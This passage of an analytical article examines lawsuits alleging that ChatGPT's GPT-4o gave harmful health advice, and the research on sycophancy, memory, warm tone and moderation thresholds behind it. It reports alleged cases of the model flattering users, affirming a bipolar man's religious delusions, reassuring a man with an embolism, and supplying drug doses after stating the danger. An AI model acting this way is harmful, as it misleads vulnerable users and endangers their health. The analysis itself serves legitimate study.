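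The parents' lawyers also make a better argument, which is that ChatGPT stated the danger and then gave him a dosage anyway. A user who reads a warning followed by instructions can easily conclude that the instructions already account for the danger.

The lawyers also allege that ChatGPT missed blurred vision and hiccups, which can indicate shallow breathing, as signs that Nelson was dying. SFGATE reports that a question about blurred vision came up in the May 17 chat. He may have had the symptom on both nights, but if he reported only hiccups on the second night, ChatGPT had much less evidence that he was dying. Even then, a large amount of kratom, nausea and a plan to add Xanax were reason enough for ChatGPT to tell him to call poison control or wake his mother.

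### What the parents claim and how OpenAI answers

The parents bring nine claims. Four allege that ChatGPT was defectively designed or lacked adequate warnings, with each allegation made under both product liability and negligence. A fifth alleges that its advice amounted to practicing medicine without a license. Another is brought under the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), and one accuses Altman personally of carelessly carrying out a task he had taken on. The remaining two arise from Nelson's death. The wrongful death claim seeks compensation for the family's own loss, and the survival action pursues the claim Nelson could have brought if he had lived.

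Besides damages, the plaintiffs want court orders requiring ChatGPT to end conversations during a medical crisis and carry fuller safety warnings. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After Teen’s Fatal Overdose*, they also want GPT-4o removed from consumer use. OpenAI had retired it from ChatGPT three months before they sued, so that order would probably change little. They also asked for a pause of ChatGPT Health, which people are using now. Winters made the same request ten weeks later.

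In January, when SFGATE asked about Nelson's death, OpenAI said that its models are designed to refuse harmful requests or handle them safely. After his parents sued, the company stressed that the version he had used is no longer available. CBS News' *Their son died of a drug overdose after consulting ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI also said its current safeguards are designed to identify distress and guide users to real-world help, and that it keeps improving them with clinicians.

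OpenAI's test results support part of this reply. GPT-4o scored 32% on realistic health conversations and 0% on hard ones, according to SFGATE, while a newer model scored higher on the realistic set in August 2025, though still below 70%. The scores measure how well answers met a list of grading criteria, so 0% doesn't mean that every answer was harmful. The comparison shows OpenAI's progress, but the parents can also use it to show how weak GPT-4o was on health questions.

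### The suit of a man with bipolar disorder

Michael Lines, a 34-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI and Altman on July 1, 2026. He appears to be the man in *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, July 29, 2026). Lines learned in 2024 that he has bipolar disorder, which causes periods of depression and mania. During mania, people may have unusual energy and sometimes lose touch with reality.

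According to Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), he at first asked ChatGPT for meal plans, powerlifting tips and a poem about a pizzeria. By the fall of 2024 he was asking GPT-4o how to relieve pain, and he had told it about his diagnosis and medication. In February 2025 he had a manic episode on a flight to Chicago and got into an altercation with the crew, who diverted the plane to Denver. His lawyers say that when he later described this to GPT-4o, it treated the episode as a supernatural experience.

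On March 1 he wrote that he believed he was the "son of man", a biblical title for Jesus, and felt lost and alone. Later in that conversation he worried that he was "just in a crazy delusion". GPT-4o called what he described "a powerful spiritual awakening" and told him that doubt was part of the journey. He attempted suicide on March 28 after ChatGPT sent messages that his lawyers say encouraged him. Paramedics found him unconscious, and he survived.

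Lines, who had a known bipolar diagnosis, was asking whether he might be delusional. Even a chatbot that never gives medical advice should have told him to contact his doctor that day. It is harder to determine how much GPT-4o changed the course of his illness. He was already manic on the plane, before GPT-4o affirmed his belief, and mania can cause religious delusions on its own. His lawyers will probably have to show that GPT-4o made the episode longer or more severe, or that it prompted the suicide attempt. Lines's doubt is useful evidence for them, because he was questioning the belief and GPT-4o gave him a reason to keep it.

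His seven claims closely match the first seven in the Nelson suit. One is under California's Business and Professions Code, the source of the unlicensed-medicine argument. Legally, this makes the case partly about medical advice, but most of what ChatGPT allegedly told him was religious.

By mid-October, CBS News had reported the suit over unlicensed mental-health advice. That may be Lines's suit, since he also says ChatGPT worsened a mental health crisis and broke California law. But CBS describes a man whom ChatGPT advised on treatment, which is only a small part of Lines's account. It's unclear whether these are one suit or two, and the comparison below counts only Lines's.

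### A schedule for reducing seizure medicine

The October 27 suit is the closest of the group to a conventional medical claim. It concerns the death of a Chinese woman with epilepsy. According to Law360, her parents say ChatGPT effectively practiced medicine without a license when it wrote the schedule for tapering her anti-seizure drug.

Tapering means lowering a dose in steps. Anti-seizure drugs make it harder for brain cells to fire together in the uncontrolled bursts that cause seizures. When someone stops taking them, especially suddenly, seizures can return and may come one after another or last long enough to be fatal. Doctors take some patients off these drugs, usually after a long time without seizures. They consider the type of epilepsy, the risk of relapse and sometimes a recording of the brain's electrical activity, then lower the dose over weeks or months while monitoring the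 patient for problems.

Neurologists often write tapering schedules, and one that looks careful could be very persuasive. The most serious mistake may have been the decision that she should stop her medication at all. If she shouldn't have, even a textbook taper was dangerous. Her parents will need to show that she followed ChatGPT's schedule and that this caused her death, since people with epilepsy can have fatal seizures while taking their medication as prescribed. It will also matter whether she had told her doctor, and why she wanted to stop.

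This case could also test OpenAI's usual reply that the problem belonged to a model it retired in February. She died in 2026, and OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13 of that year. If she got the schedule after that date, a newer model wrote it and that reply would not apply.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | What the user asked | What ChatGPT allegedly did | Harm | Model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
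| Winters | Why he was dizzy, and whether to go to the hospital | Told him he had dysautonomia and should rest at home | Pulmonary embolism; survived | GPT-4o |
| Nelson | How to combine drugs safely and relieve nausea | Gave drug combinations and doses | Fatal overdose at 19 | GPT-4o |
| Lines | Spiritual guidance, and whether he was delusional | Affirmed his religious delusions | Suicide attempt; survived | GPT-4o |
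| Woman with epilepsy | Apparently, how to come off her medication | Wrote a tapering schedule | Died in 2026 | Unclear |

The alleged mistakes differ enough that a single fix is unlikely to prevent them all. Winters says ChatGPT failed to recognize an emergency. In Nelson's case, it recognized at least some of the danger and helped anyway. Better medical knowledge would have done little to help him, because GPT-4o already had the information that mixing sedatives can stop someone's breathing. The epilepsy case may depend on a decision that no chatbot should make alone, however good its medical knowledge, because the patient needs someone to monitor her afterward.

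All four people had some contact with medical care. An emergency crew examined Winters, Nelson went to a clinic the day before he died, Lines was in regular treatment, and the woman with epilepsy had medication for it. But none of them could ask a doctor each time a question came up, while ChatGPT was always available, which helps explain why they relied on it so much. Their contact with medical care also lets OpenAI point to other people's decisions.

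Tech Justice Law and the Social Media Victims Law Center represent the plaintiffs in the first three cases, and their complaints use some of the same material. For example, the lawyers for Nelson's parents and for Lines both quote an OpenAI employee saying that the company planned GPT-4o's launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. An allegation about OpenAI that appears in several complaints is usually one piece of evidence repeated. The chats are separate evidence because they are different in each case.

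These cases also don't show how often ChatGPT gives dangerous advice. Hundreds of millions of people ask it about their health, and those who get good answers have no reason to sue. Many who get bad answers won't sue either, because they weren't harmed or never connected the harm to the advice.

### Was Winters's suit the first of its kind?

Futurism called Winters's suit the first known case of its type, and Jezebel made a similar claim in its headline, *OpenAI Faces Its First Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Offering Near-Deadly Medical Advice* (2026). Jezebel's claim is defensible if "near-deadly" is read literally, because Winters survived and Nelson didn't. Futurism's is harder to defend, because in May it had published Dupré's *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT Medical Advice That Allegedly Killed College Student*, whose headline already described the Nelson case as a suit over medical advice.

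The lawyers for Nelson's parents also present the case as one about medical advice. Gizmodo quotes them as writing that "Sam died by taking the medical advice ChatGPT was programmed to provide". In Daily Journal's *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use*, a lawyer for the family describes the suit as the first of several about false medical information, rather than suicide coaching or delusion. On that account, Winters's suit, from the same law firms, was a later one in the series.

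The most likely reason for the label is that Winters is closer to what most people mean by a patient. He was sick, described his symptoms, and asked what was wrong and whether he should go to the hospital. Nelson mostly wanted to get high without dying, so reporters could treat his case as a drug story. But the distinction is weaker on the last night, when he felt sick after taking one drug and asked whether another would help, the kind of question people ask pharmacists every day. It would be more accurate to call Nelson's the first known suit over ChatGPT's medical advice and Winters's the first known suit over its handling of an illness.

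Most earlier suits against OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users concerned suicide or delusion. Fortune (2025) reported that seven of them were filed in California courts on a single day in November 2025, on behalf of six adults and a 17-year-old. Four of the seven people had died by suicide, and the other three cases involved other mental health crises. The same two organizations filed all seven suits. The lawyers' request to group them, Social Media Victims Law Center's *In re* (2025), calls them the "ChatGPT Psychological Harm Litigation" in its title.

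Nelson and Winters were both trying to stay safe and were allegedly hurt because ChatGPT gave them bad information about their bodies, so psychological harm doesn't describe their cases very well. Their lawyers have a more concrete standard than lawyers in psychological harm cases do. A toxicologist can say whether anyone should add Xanax to kratom, and a doctor can say what new groin pain means in a man who has spent weeks in a recliner. Experts can also testify that a chatbot deepened someone's despair, but they would have to reconstruct that person's state of mind, and in the suicide cases the defense can argue that the person intended the harm.

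The two kinds of case overlap. ChatGPT was affectionate with Nelson and told him he was never alone, and it gave Winters religious encouragement. Their lawyers say this made both men more likely to trust the medical answers. In the suicide and delusion suits, the warmth and agreement are most of the alleged harm. Despite his diagnosis and the unlicensed-medicine claim, Lines's case fits better with those suits because his main complaint is that GPT-4o agreed with him.

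## Design features blamed for the advice

The plaintiffs' lawyers argue that OpenAI built GPT-4o in ways that made wrong answers more likely and easier to believe. In Winters's complaint, Tech Justice Law and its partners list sycophancy, stored memory, humanlike design, encouragement to keep chatting and "compressed context windows". They also blame OpenAI for not making ChatGPT end conversations during a medical crisis. Researchers have tested several of these features, but mostly on other models and in much shorter conversations than Winters's.

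### Sycophancy and the update OpenAI withdrew

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with and please the user at the expense of accuracy. One source is the last stage of training, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes. The developers have the model write responses to a prompt, rate them with several reward signals, and adjust the model to make higher-rated responses more likely. The signals measure qualities such as whether a response is correct, safe and liked by users. The outcome depends on how heavily the developers weight each signal.

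Suppose a worried user describes a symptom, and the model can either urge a checkup or reassure him. In this invented example, urging a checkup gets 0.9 for correctness and 0.4 for user approval, while reassurance gets 0.6 and 0.9. If correctness counts for 80% of the total, urging a checkup scores higher, 0.80 to 0.66. If the two signals count equally, reassurance scores higher, 0.75 to 0.65, and training pushes the model toward it, although nobody intended that.

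On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing a GPT-4o update that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. Some expert testers had felt it was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and users in a small trial liked the model. OpenAI started withdrawing the update on April 28 and later said launching it was "the wrong call".

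The episode helps the plaintiffs less than it appears to. None of the dated chats quoted by Winters's lawyers or known from the Nelson and Lines cases took place in those few days. OpenAI had already withdrawn that version by June, when ChatGPT was advising Winters to stay in his recliner. His lawyers also quote OpenAI's admission that it "did not fully account for" how conversations evolve, as if it described GPT-4o in general. The full sentence, which the software developer Willison (2025) reproduces on his blog, is about "this update".

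But OpenAI also said it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, so the earlier version may have been sycophantic too. By May 2, a month before Winters's first dizzy spell, the company had publicly acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" and that this needed great care.

### Do models give in to patients?

*The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of sycophancy in diagnosis. The researchers gave nine models 1,391 medical cases, rewritten in the patient's voice, and asked for the five most likely diagnoses. A model also played the patient and insisted on a particular diagnosis for three turns without adding any symptoms, so new medical evidence couldn't explain a change in the diagnosing model's answer.

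When the patient's diagnosis was wrong, the models moved it to the top of their list in 23.2% of conversations, rising to 32.1% when it resembled the right one. The most persuasive patients, who claimed to have a rare disease and a long history of doctors dismissing them, succeeded 43.0% of the time. Winters had a similar history with doctors, by his own account.

Newer models did better. GPT-5.6 Luna, the default for free ChatGPT users until October, adopted a plausible wrong diagnosis in 15.7% of conversations, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 10.7%. But Luna also often dropped its original diagnosis for a third one, and in total it changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of those conversations. Both models also lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The researchers did not test GPT-4o, and they switched off the models'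 extended reasoning. Their cases also contained more clinical detail than most patients would give.

These results fit Winters's story only partly. ChatGPT, not Winters, suggested the dysautonomia diagnosis, and he then asked repeatedly whether it was sure he didn't need professional care. In the experiment, the models changed their leading diagnosis 65.0% of the time when patients voiced only mild doubt, without naming another illness. If GPT-4o gave in that easily, Winters's doubts should have made it more likely to send him to the hospital. Similarly, when Lines wondered whether he was delusional, GPT-4o argued that he wasn't.

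The lawyers' best answer is probably that a frightened person who asks "are you sure?" is often hoping for a yes. On that reading, GPT-4o pleased Winters by reassuring him, even though it disagreed with what he said. The experiment didn't measure that kind of sycophancy.

### Memory

ChatGPT can save short notes about details that seem useful, and since April 2025 it has also drawn on a user's past chats through a background process that OpenAI calls "dreaming". The system gives the model this material with the user's new message, so the model can answer as if it knew the person. This memory feature was on by default, and Winters left it on. His profile described him as "faith-centered" and "analytical", a man "navigating complex health challenges" who looked for logical medical explanations.

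ChatGPT's memory could lead it to treat a guess as a fact. If it recorded dysautonomia as one of Winters's conditions in June, its later answers would have started from a diagnosis that no doctor had made. The profile lines his lawyers quote don't mention dysautonomia, so this is only a possibility. OpenAI acknowledges that saved memories tend to become outdated and eventually incorrect. According to OpenAI's help page, a saved memory can also remain after the user deletes the original chat.

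Memory can also make a model more agreeable. *PersistBench* (2026) defines "memory-induced sycophancy" as a stored belief or trait influencing an answer that should be neutral and factual. Medical answers are a difficult case because they should depend on the patient's medical history but not on his hopes or religion.

*Recalling Too Well* (2026) used generated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception to compare models that used a memory system with models that used the chat history. Memory made sycophancy worse across five models and three memory systems, and the step that extracts notes from a chat contributed substantially. This may be because a short note can keep what the user believed but lose the correction that followed.

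*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that memory profiles were associated with more agreement in some models but not in Meta's Llama 4 Scout, and that context about the user didn't make OpenAI's GPT 5.1 more sycophantic. OpenAI said in May 2025 that memory had worsened sycophancy in some cases, but that the company had no evidence of a broad increase.

Winters's lawyers blame ChatGPT's memory feature for keeping him attached to the chatbot, but they also say OpenAI should have used the stored information to spot the danger. Both claims could be true. A doctor would have wanted to know that Winters had spent weeks in a chair, so storing his faith and pelvic trouble but leaving that out would have been a mistake.

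### Humanlike and emotional language

GPT-4o told Winters "I've got your back" and "I'm always here for you". His lawyers argue that this language won his trust. It may also have made the advice worse.

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models, including GPT-4o, on real chatbot conversations in which the chatbots' replies had been rewritten in a warmer style with the same content. The models' error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical exam questions and by about 7.4 points on average across four tests. When the user expressed sadness, the average increase was 11.9 points. The warmer models were also more likely to endorse a user's false belief.

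To check that retraining alone hadn't caused the damage, the researchers trained three of the models on cold, direct versions of the same replies. Those models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models kept most of their scores on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so a developer relying on those tests could easily miss the problem.

The experiment is good evidence that making GPT-4o warmer can make it less accurate. It doesn't show how much accuracy GPT-4o had already lost through OpenAI's personality training, because the comparison starts from the model OpenAI released. The researchers also tested sadness, anger and happiness, but not fear, the emotion Winters mostly expressed.

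### Follow-up offers

GPT-4o often ended a medical answer by offering to do more. After writing a supplement schedule for Winters, it offered several times to "fine-tune" the schedule. After approving his two antidepressants, it offered a "step-by-step plan" for starting one, adding the other and trying to stand. Each time a user says yes to such an offer, the next plan can be more specific, so a conversation can go from a general question to dosing instructions without the user ever asking for a dose.

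The lawyers say OpenAI designed these offers to keep people chatting. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI denied having that goal and said it doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks. But its account of the April update lists usage patterns among the things it checks when it tests a new model on some users. Tracking usage isn't the same as training a model to prolong conversations, and internal documents would be much better evidence of OpenAI's intentions than the chats.

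Whatever the motive, the offers had a medical drawback. Offering another recovery plan meant treating the diagnosis as already right. Doctors also keep conversations going, but they do it by asking questions that could change their minds. If a patient reports a sore groin, a doctor might ask whether one leg is swollen.

### Long conversations

OpenAI has admitted that safety training can degrade in long chats. In its example, ChatGPT correctly refers someone to a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, gives an answer that goes against its safeguards.

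A model writes each reply by continuing the text it has been given. As a conversation grows, its messages, including the model's own earlier advice, probably have more influence relative to what the model learned in training. A model that has recommended rest 20 times would therefore be more likely to recommend it again. The context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, is also limited. Older messages may drop out or survive only as a summary, which is presumably what the lawyers mean by "compressed". ChatGPT might then have had no access in July to what Winters wrote when he was lying on the floor in June.

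Experiments support a modest version of this. In *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), five models gave sycophantic medical answers 6.99% of the time in conversations with several turns, compared with 2.53% in single exchanges. The rates ranged by model from about 14% for one version of DeepSeek-R1 to under 1% for GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released for anyone to download.

A low average doesn't rule out individual failures. *MedPRESS* (2026), a test in which a patient presses an unsafe belief for five turns, includes an example from the same GPT-OSS-120B about taking two products that both contain the painkiller acetaminophen. The model gave safe advice for three turns, then agreed with the patient after he cited outside evidence and challenged the model directly.

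The conversations in both experiments were far shorter than Winters's or Nelson's chats, so OpenAI's own admission is still the best evidence about very long conversations. A long conversation may not be necessary, since Manoranjan and colleagues found that most changes of diagnosis came right after the patient's first objection.

### Disappearing disclaimers

Winters's lawyers say that ChatGPT gave fewer disclaimers as his conversations got longer. Changes to the model could also explain a decline. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025, including GPT-4o, on 500 common patient questions. The share of answers with a medical disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 0.97% for the 2025 models. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, but GPT-4o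 showed the same trend on questions about mammograms, with disclaimers falling from 11.7% of answers in its May 2024 version to none in its November version.

They used standardized prompts rather than long conversations, so part of the decline in Winters's chats may have come from OpenAI's updates. If so, his lawyers would still have a complaint about OpenAI's design, but it would be a different complaint.

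The researchers counted only explicit statements that the model is not a medical professional or can't replace one as disclaimers, so telling the user to consult a doctor didn't count. By that standard, the part Winters's lawyers quote from ChatGPT's October 2024 answer about his numb thigh had no disclaimer, though they treat the answer as a good one.

Advice to see a doctor probably matters more than a disclaimer that ChatGPT isn't a doctor. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) found that every model they tested, including GPT-4o, gave more disclaimers and more urgent referrals for more urgent questions. So GPT-4o could respond to urgency when it recognized it, but in Winters's case it may have treated each new symptom as part of a condition it had already called manageable.

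In *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*, O'Donnell interviews Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher who was not involved in the disclaimer study. Pataranutaporn suggests that companies may drop disclaimers to win users' trust. Bringing disclaimers back might not achieve much. Manoranjan and colleagues cite research in which warnings about sycophancy changed how people saw an AI system but not how much it influenced them.

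### Why the moderation system might miss a slow decline

Besides training the model itself, OpenAI uses moderation classifiers, programs that estimate how likely a text is to belong to a category such as self-harm. According to Winters's lawyers, the system scores every message in real time for each risk category and compares the score with a threshold. If the threshold were 0.8, a message that scored 0.9 would trigger an action, such as blocking the reply. OpenAI has confirmed that it automatically blocks responses that its classifiers flag as going against the model's safety training. It has also said that when harmful content gets through, the classifier has usually underestimated how severe the content is.

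Lowering the threshold would catch more of these cases but cause more false alarms. Forty million people ask health questions each day, so a system that wrongly interrupted 1% of them would interrupt 400,000 people a day.

Such a system could miss a slow medical decline. The safeguards OpenAI describes publicly concentrate on self-harm and violence, and they may have no category for untreated illness. Even if they did, scoring each message separately could miss the pattern. Dizziness might score 0.1, weeks in a recliner 0.2 and a tender groin 0.2. None comes near 0.8, although a doctor who heard all three together would be worried. ChatGPT's replies would also look harmless, since "take it easy" is reasonable advice for many dizzy people. The June 10 episode was less subtle, because a medical classifier could reasonably flag a single message from a man who has to crawl to the bathroom.

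Winters's lawyers argue that OpenAI could have stopped his conversations because it already blocks requests for song lyrics. The comparison is weak because software can match a reply against known lyrics, but recognizing a missed embolism takes the medical judgment that GPT-4o allegedly lacked. The argument works better for Nelson, because his chats mentioned sedatives by name and ChatGPT's answers included doses.

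On May 14, 2026, two days after Nelson's parents sued, OpenAI announced a partial fix for missing warning signs that are scattered across chats. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short temporary notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can use in later chats. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.5 Instant across multiple conversations, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of possible harm to others. An earlier update had reduced poor responses to people in distress by 65–80%, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

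Newer models probably handle these crises better. But the safety summaries don't cover physical illness, and OpenAI mentions only biology and cybersecurity as areas for possible expansion. Someone in Winters's position would still depend on the model detecting the pattern without a summary.

### How a new symptom could become "another minor piece"

These features could have combined to produce the answer about his groin that Winters got hours before the embolism. The explanation below is a hypothesis, because no outsider has examined how the system behaved in these chats.

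By July 2025 ChatGPT had months of information about Winters's gut and pelvic floor, along with its own diagnosis of dysautonomia. If the system gave the model notes on those conditions and on his faith when he asked about the tenderness, but nothing about his weeks in the recliner, the model would have had a familiar explanation for the pain but not the best reason to suspect a clot.

ChatGPT could still have told him to get the pain checked that day, but that would have contradicted weeks of its own advice and alarmed a man who was already afraid. It avoided both by explaining the pain as part of his pelvic history. If training had rewarded answers that users like, it would have made this answer more likely, and the warm style would explain the line about God. A moderation classifier probably would not have blocked the reply, because it contained no dangerous instructions.

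The phrase "another minor piece of the long story" fits this account, since a model without his history could hardly have written it. That history may have come from saved memory or from earlier in the same chat. A simpler possible explanation is that GPT-4o would have reassured any man his age who described groin pain, since most groin pain is harmless.

As with Nelson's chats, OpenAI could test this by asking GPT-4o the question again, removing the notes, the fear and the warm style one at a time. If the model still reassured him without any of them, the main problem would be its medical judgment. If it told him to go to the hospital as soon as someone added that he had spent weeks in a recliner, the most harmful thing about its memory may have been that it left this out.

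## Product liability and negligence claims

Even if an experiment showed which feature produced the answer about Winters's groin, he would still need a legal basis for holding OpenAI liable for it. He makes eight claims. The first four allege, under both strict liability and negligence, that OpenAI designed GPT-4o badly and didn't warn people properly. Strict liability makes a company pay for injuries from a defective product even if it was careful, while negligence requires Winters to prove that OpenAI was careless. Sam Nelson's parents make the same four claims, so they face many of the same legal questions.

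### Two tests for a defective design

In Barker v. Lull Engineering (1978), California's Supreme Court gave plaintiffs two ways to prove a design defect. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use. Under the risk-benefit test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. Under this second test, the plaintiff only has to show that the design caused the injury, and the maker then has to prove that the benefits were greater. This shift helps Winters a lot, because OpenAI holds the test results and usage data needed for the comparison.

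His lawyers at Tech Justice Law use both tests, but they apply the first one to the wrong facts. They write that a reasonable consumer would not expect a chatbot to encourage "delusional and conspiratorial convictions" during a mental health crisis. Winters doesn't say he was delusional. The sentence would suit Michael Lines's case much better, and the lawyers probably reused it from a suit of that kind. They make a more relevant argument in the claim about warnings, that consumers wouldn't expect ChatGPT to discourage people from getting care they badly need.

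Even with the right expectation, a judge may not let the jury use this test. In Soule v. General Motors (1994), the same court limited it to products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience. Soule hurt her ankles in a car crash, and the court said ordinary drivers don't know how a car's frame should behave in a particular collision. OpenAI can argue that people know even less about how a language model should behave. The plaintiff can reply that jurors don't need to understand the model to know what anyone should tell a man who has to crawl to the bathroom. The June 10 episode therefore fits this test better than the answer about his groin, since many people don't know that a clot can cause soreness there.

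Under the risk-benefit test, jurors consider how serious the danger is, how likely it is, and whether a safer design was feasible at a reasonable cost and without making the product worse. The danger was clearly serious, but its likelihood is much harder to estimate because the lawsuits don't show how often GPT-4o's answers led people to forgo care they needed. OpenAI can also point to people who got help because of ChatGPT, such as the woman in Indonesia whose family took her to the hospital after it warned of a stroke.

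But that example shows the benefit of having ChatGPT at all, while Winters objects to particular features. A version of GPT-4o with less flattery and fewer follow-up offers would presumably have been just as good at recognizing a stroke. OpenAI's defense will be stronger if it can show that those features helped users. Memory is probably the easiest to defend, since a chatbot that forgets a patient's drug list can be dangerous too.

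### Was a safer design feasible?

The lawyers argue in the complaint that a safer design would automatically end a conversation during a medical crisis. They say this was feasible because OpenAI already had ChatGPT refuse requests for song lyrics, movie scripts and instructions for making poison. Although these examples show that OpenAI could stop a conversation, they don't show that it could reliably recognize a medical emergency.

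Ending the conversation could also have been the wrong response. On June 10 Winters was lying on the floor with his phone in his hand, and cutting him off would have left him without advice. It would have been safer for ChatGPT to keep telling him to call 911 until he did.

ChatGPT's behavior is better evidence that this was possible. In October 2024 it told Winters when to seek medical attention for a numb thigh, and in May 2025 it told someone using Nelson's account that a huge dose of Xanax was a life-threatening emergency. GPT-4o could therefore give the right kind of answer, and OpenAI would have to explain why it couldn't make the model do so more consistently.

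The lawyers can also cite OpenAI's statements that its newer models are better at recognizing urgent cases, although a model from 2026 doesn't prove what the company could have built by 2025. California normally bars using later improvements as evidence of negligence, so that companies don't put off fixing things for fear of a lawsuit. In Ault v. International Harvester (1974), the state's Supreme Court held that this rule doesn't apply to strict liability claims. Jurors could therefore consider the newer models when deciding a strict liability claim but have to ignore them when deciding negligence.

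### Warnings, terms of use and the October 2025 policy

A company must warn consumers about dangers it knew of, or could have known of from the science available at the time. The lawyers point to GPT-4o's system card, OpenAI's August 2024 public report on the model's abilities and risks. In it, OpenAI called for more research on emotional overreliance and medical uses. That makes it hard for OpenAI to argue that nobody could have foreseen the problem, although OpenAI did not admit that GPT-4o might tell a sick person to stay home.

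The lawyers quote ChatGPT's label warning users that it "can make mistakes" and that they should check important information, but they call the label "small" and "meager". Its generality may matter more than its size, because the same words cover a wrong date in a history essay and a missed embolism, so a user can't learn from them how serious a mistake might be. Winters also received specific reassurance from ChatGPT, in answers that described his recovery plan as "physiologically sound" and his groin pain as "not something dangerous". Most people would give more weight to an answer about their own symptoms than to a standard line at the bottom of the screen.

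OpenAI went further in its terms of use, under which people use ChatGPT at their "sole risk" and should not treat its output as their only source of truth. The company cited those terms in the suit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, according to Malik in *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*. In the terms, OpenAI also told users not to rely on ChatGPT as a substitute for professional advice. Raine and Winters used ChatGPT in overlapping months, so much the same terms probably applied to both. The warning was fairly clear, but OpenAI put it in a long legal document that few people read. California courts generally don't let a manufacturer use a contract to escape strict liability for injuring a consumer, so the "sole risk" clause may not help OpenAI much against strict liability claims.

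Winters's lawyers also rely on OpenAI's October 29, 2025, change to its usage policies. They say the old policies prohibited users from giving medical advice to others through ChatGPT, while the new ones explicitly prohibited users from getting personalized medical advice without a licensed professional. They argue that OpenAI recognized the danger only after Winters had nearly died.

That reading goes further than the policy's text. OpenAI prohibited the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice", unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. A patient asking about his own dizziness isn't providing advice the way a clinic or an app developer does. After news reports that ChatGPT would stop giving health advice, OpenAI's head of health research, Karan Singhal, said the model's behavior had not changed. In January the company announced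 ChatGPT Health, which would make little sense if users had no right to ask about their own health.

The policy is therefore weak evidence for both sides. OpenAI can't easily accuse Winters of breaking a rule that didn't yet exist and probably didn't apply to him, and his lawyers would have difficulty presenting the policy as an admission that patients should never have asked ChatGPT these questions.

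The plaintiffs suggest that OpenAI should have prominently disclosed how inaccurate GPT-4o's medical advice was and what could happen to people who followed it. They will also have to show that such a warning would have changed what Winters did. He had already ignored people who told him to go to the hospital, so OpenAI can argue that he would have ignored an on-screen notice too. But he trusted ChatGPT more than he trusted those people, so he might have listened if the warning had come up in the chat itself.

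### What negligence adds

Negligence gives Winters a way to win even if a court decides that ChatGPT isn't a product. In *Social Media Cases* (2023), young people sued several social media companies, saying the platforms were addictive and had harmed their mental health. Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles County Superior Court dismissed the product liability claims but let a negligence claim go ahead. Another trial judge doesn't have to follow that decision, but OpenAI's lawyers will surely cite it.

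In a negligence case, jurors also look at how the company behaved. Winters's lawyers allege that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o's safety testing. They quote Jan Leike, who led safety research there and left days after the launch, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In reply, Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do. The lawyers also quote William Saunders, a former researcher, calling OpenAI's safety work "rushed and not very solid". But Saunders resigned in February 2024, three months before the launch, so his comment is better evidence of the company's general practices than of GPT-4o's final tests.

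Even if OpenAI rushed its testing, more testing might not have helped Winters. His lawyers need to identify a test that a careful company would have run and that would have exposed the problem. They could propose one in which a simulated patient reports worsening symptoms over several weeks. Punitive damages have a higher standard of proof, and the lawyers would have to show by clear and convincing evidence that OpenAI acted with malice, oppression or fraud. They allege that it consciously disregarded users' safety.

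OpenAI has denied responsibility in a Florida suit over a mass shooting, arguing that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It also argues that it had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. Those arguments fit Winters's case less well because he was the user and kept telling ChatGPT about his symptoms.

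### Would better advice have prevented the embolism?

Causation is probably the hardest part of the case. California's standard jury instructions define a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it doesn't have to be the only cause. The defendant's conduct usually doesn't count if the same harm would have happened without it.

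The jury therefore has to imagine the same summer with a better-designed ChatGPT that told Winters to get help. It first has to decide whether he would have done so. He repeatedly asked ChatGPT if it was sure he didn't need a doctor, and he asked about the hospital only hours before the emergency. He called 911 himself when he got much worse. This suggests he was willing to get care. But his doctors had frustrated him for years, and he stayed home even though he was married to a nurse and his church thought he was crazy not to go.

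If he had gone, doctors would also have had to find the clots, which the emergency crew did not do on June 8. If he had small embolisms by then, a chest scan could well have shown them, but doctors order that scan only when they suspect a clot. According to the complaint, the hospital doctors thought earlier clots had "possibly" caused his dizziness.

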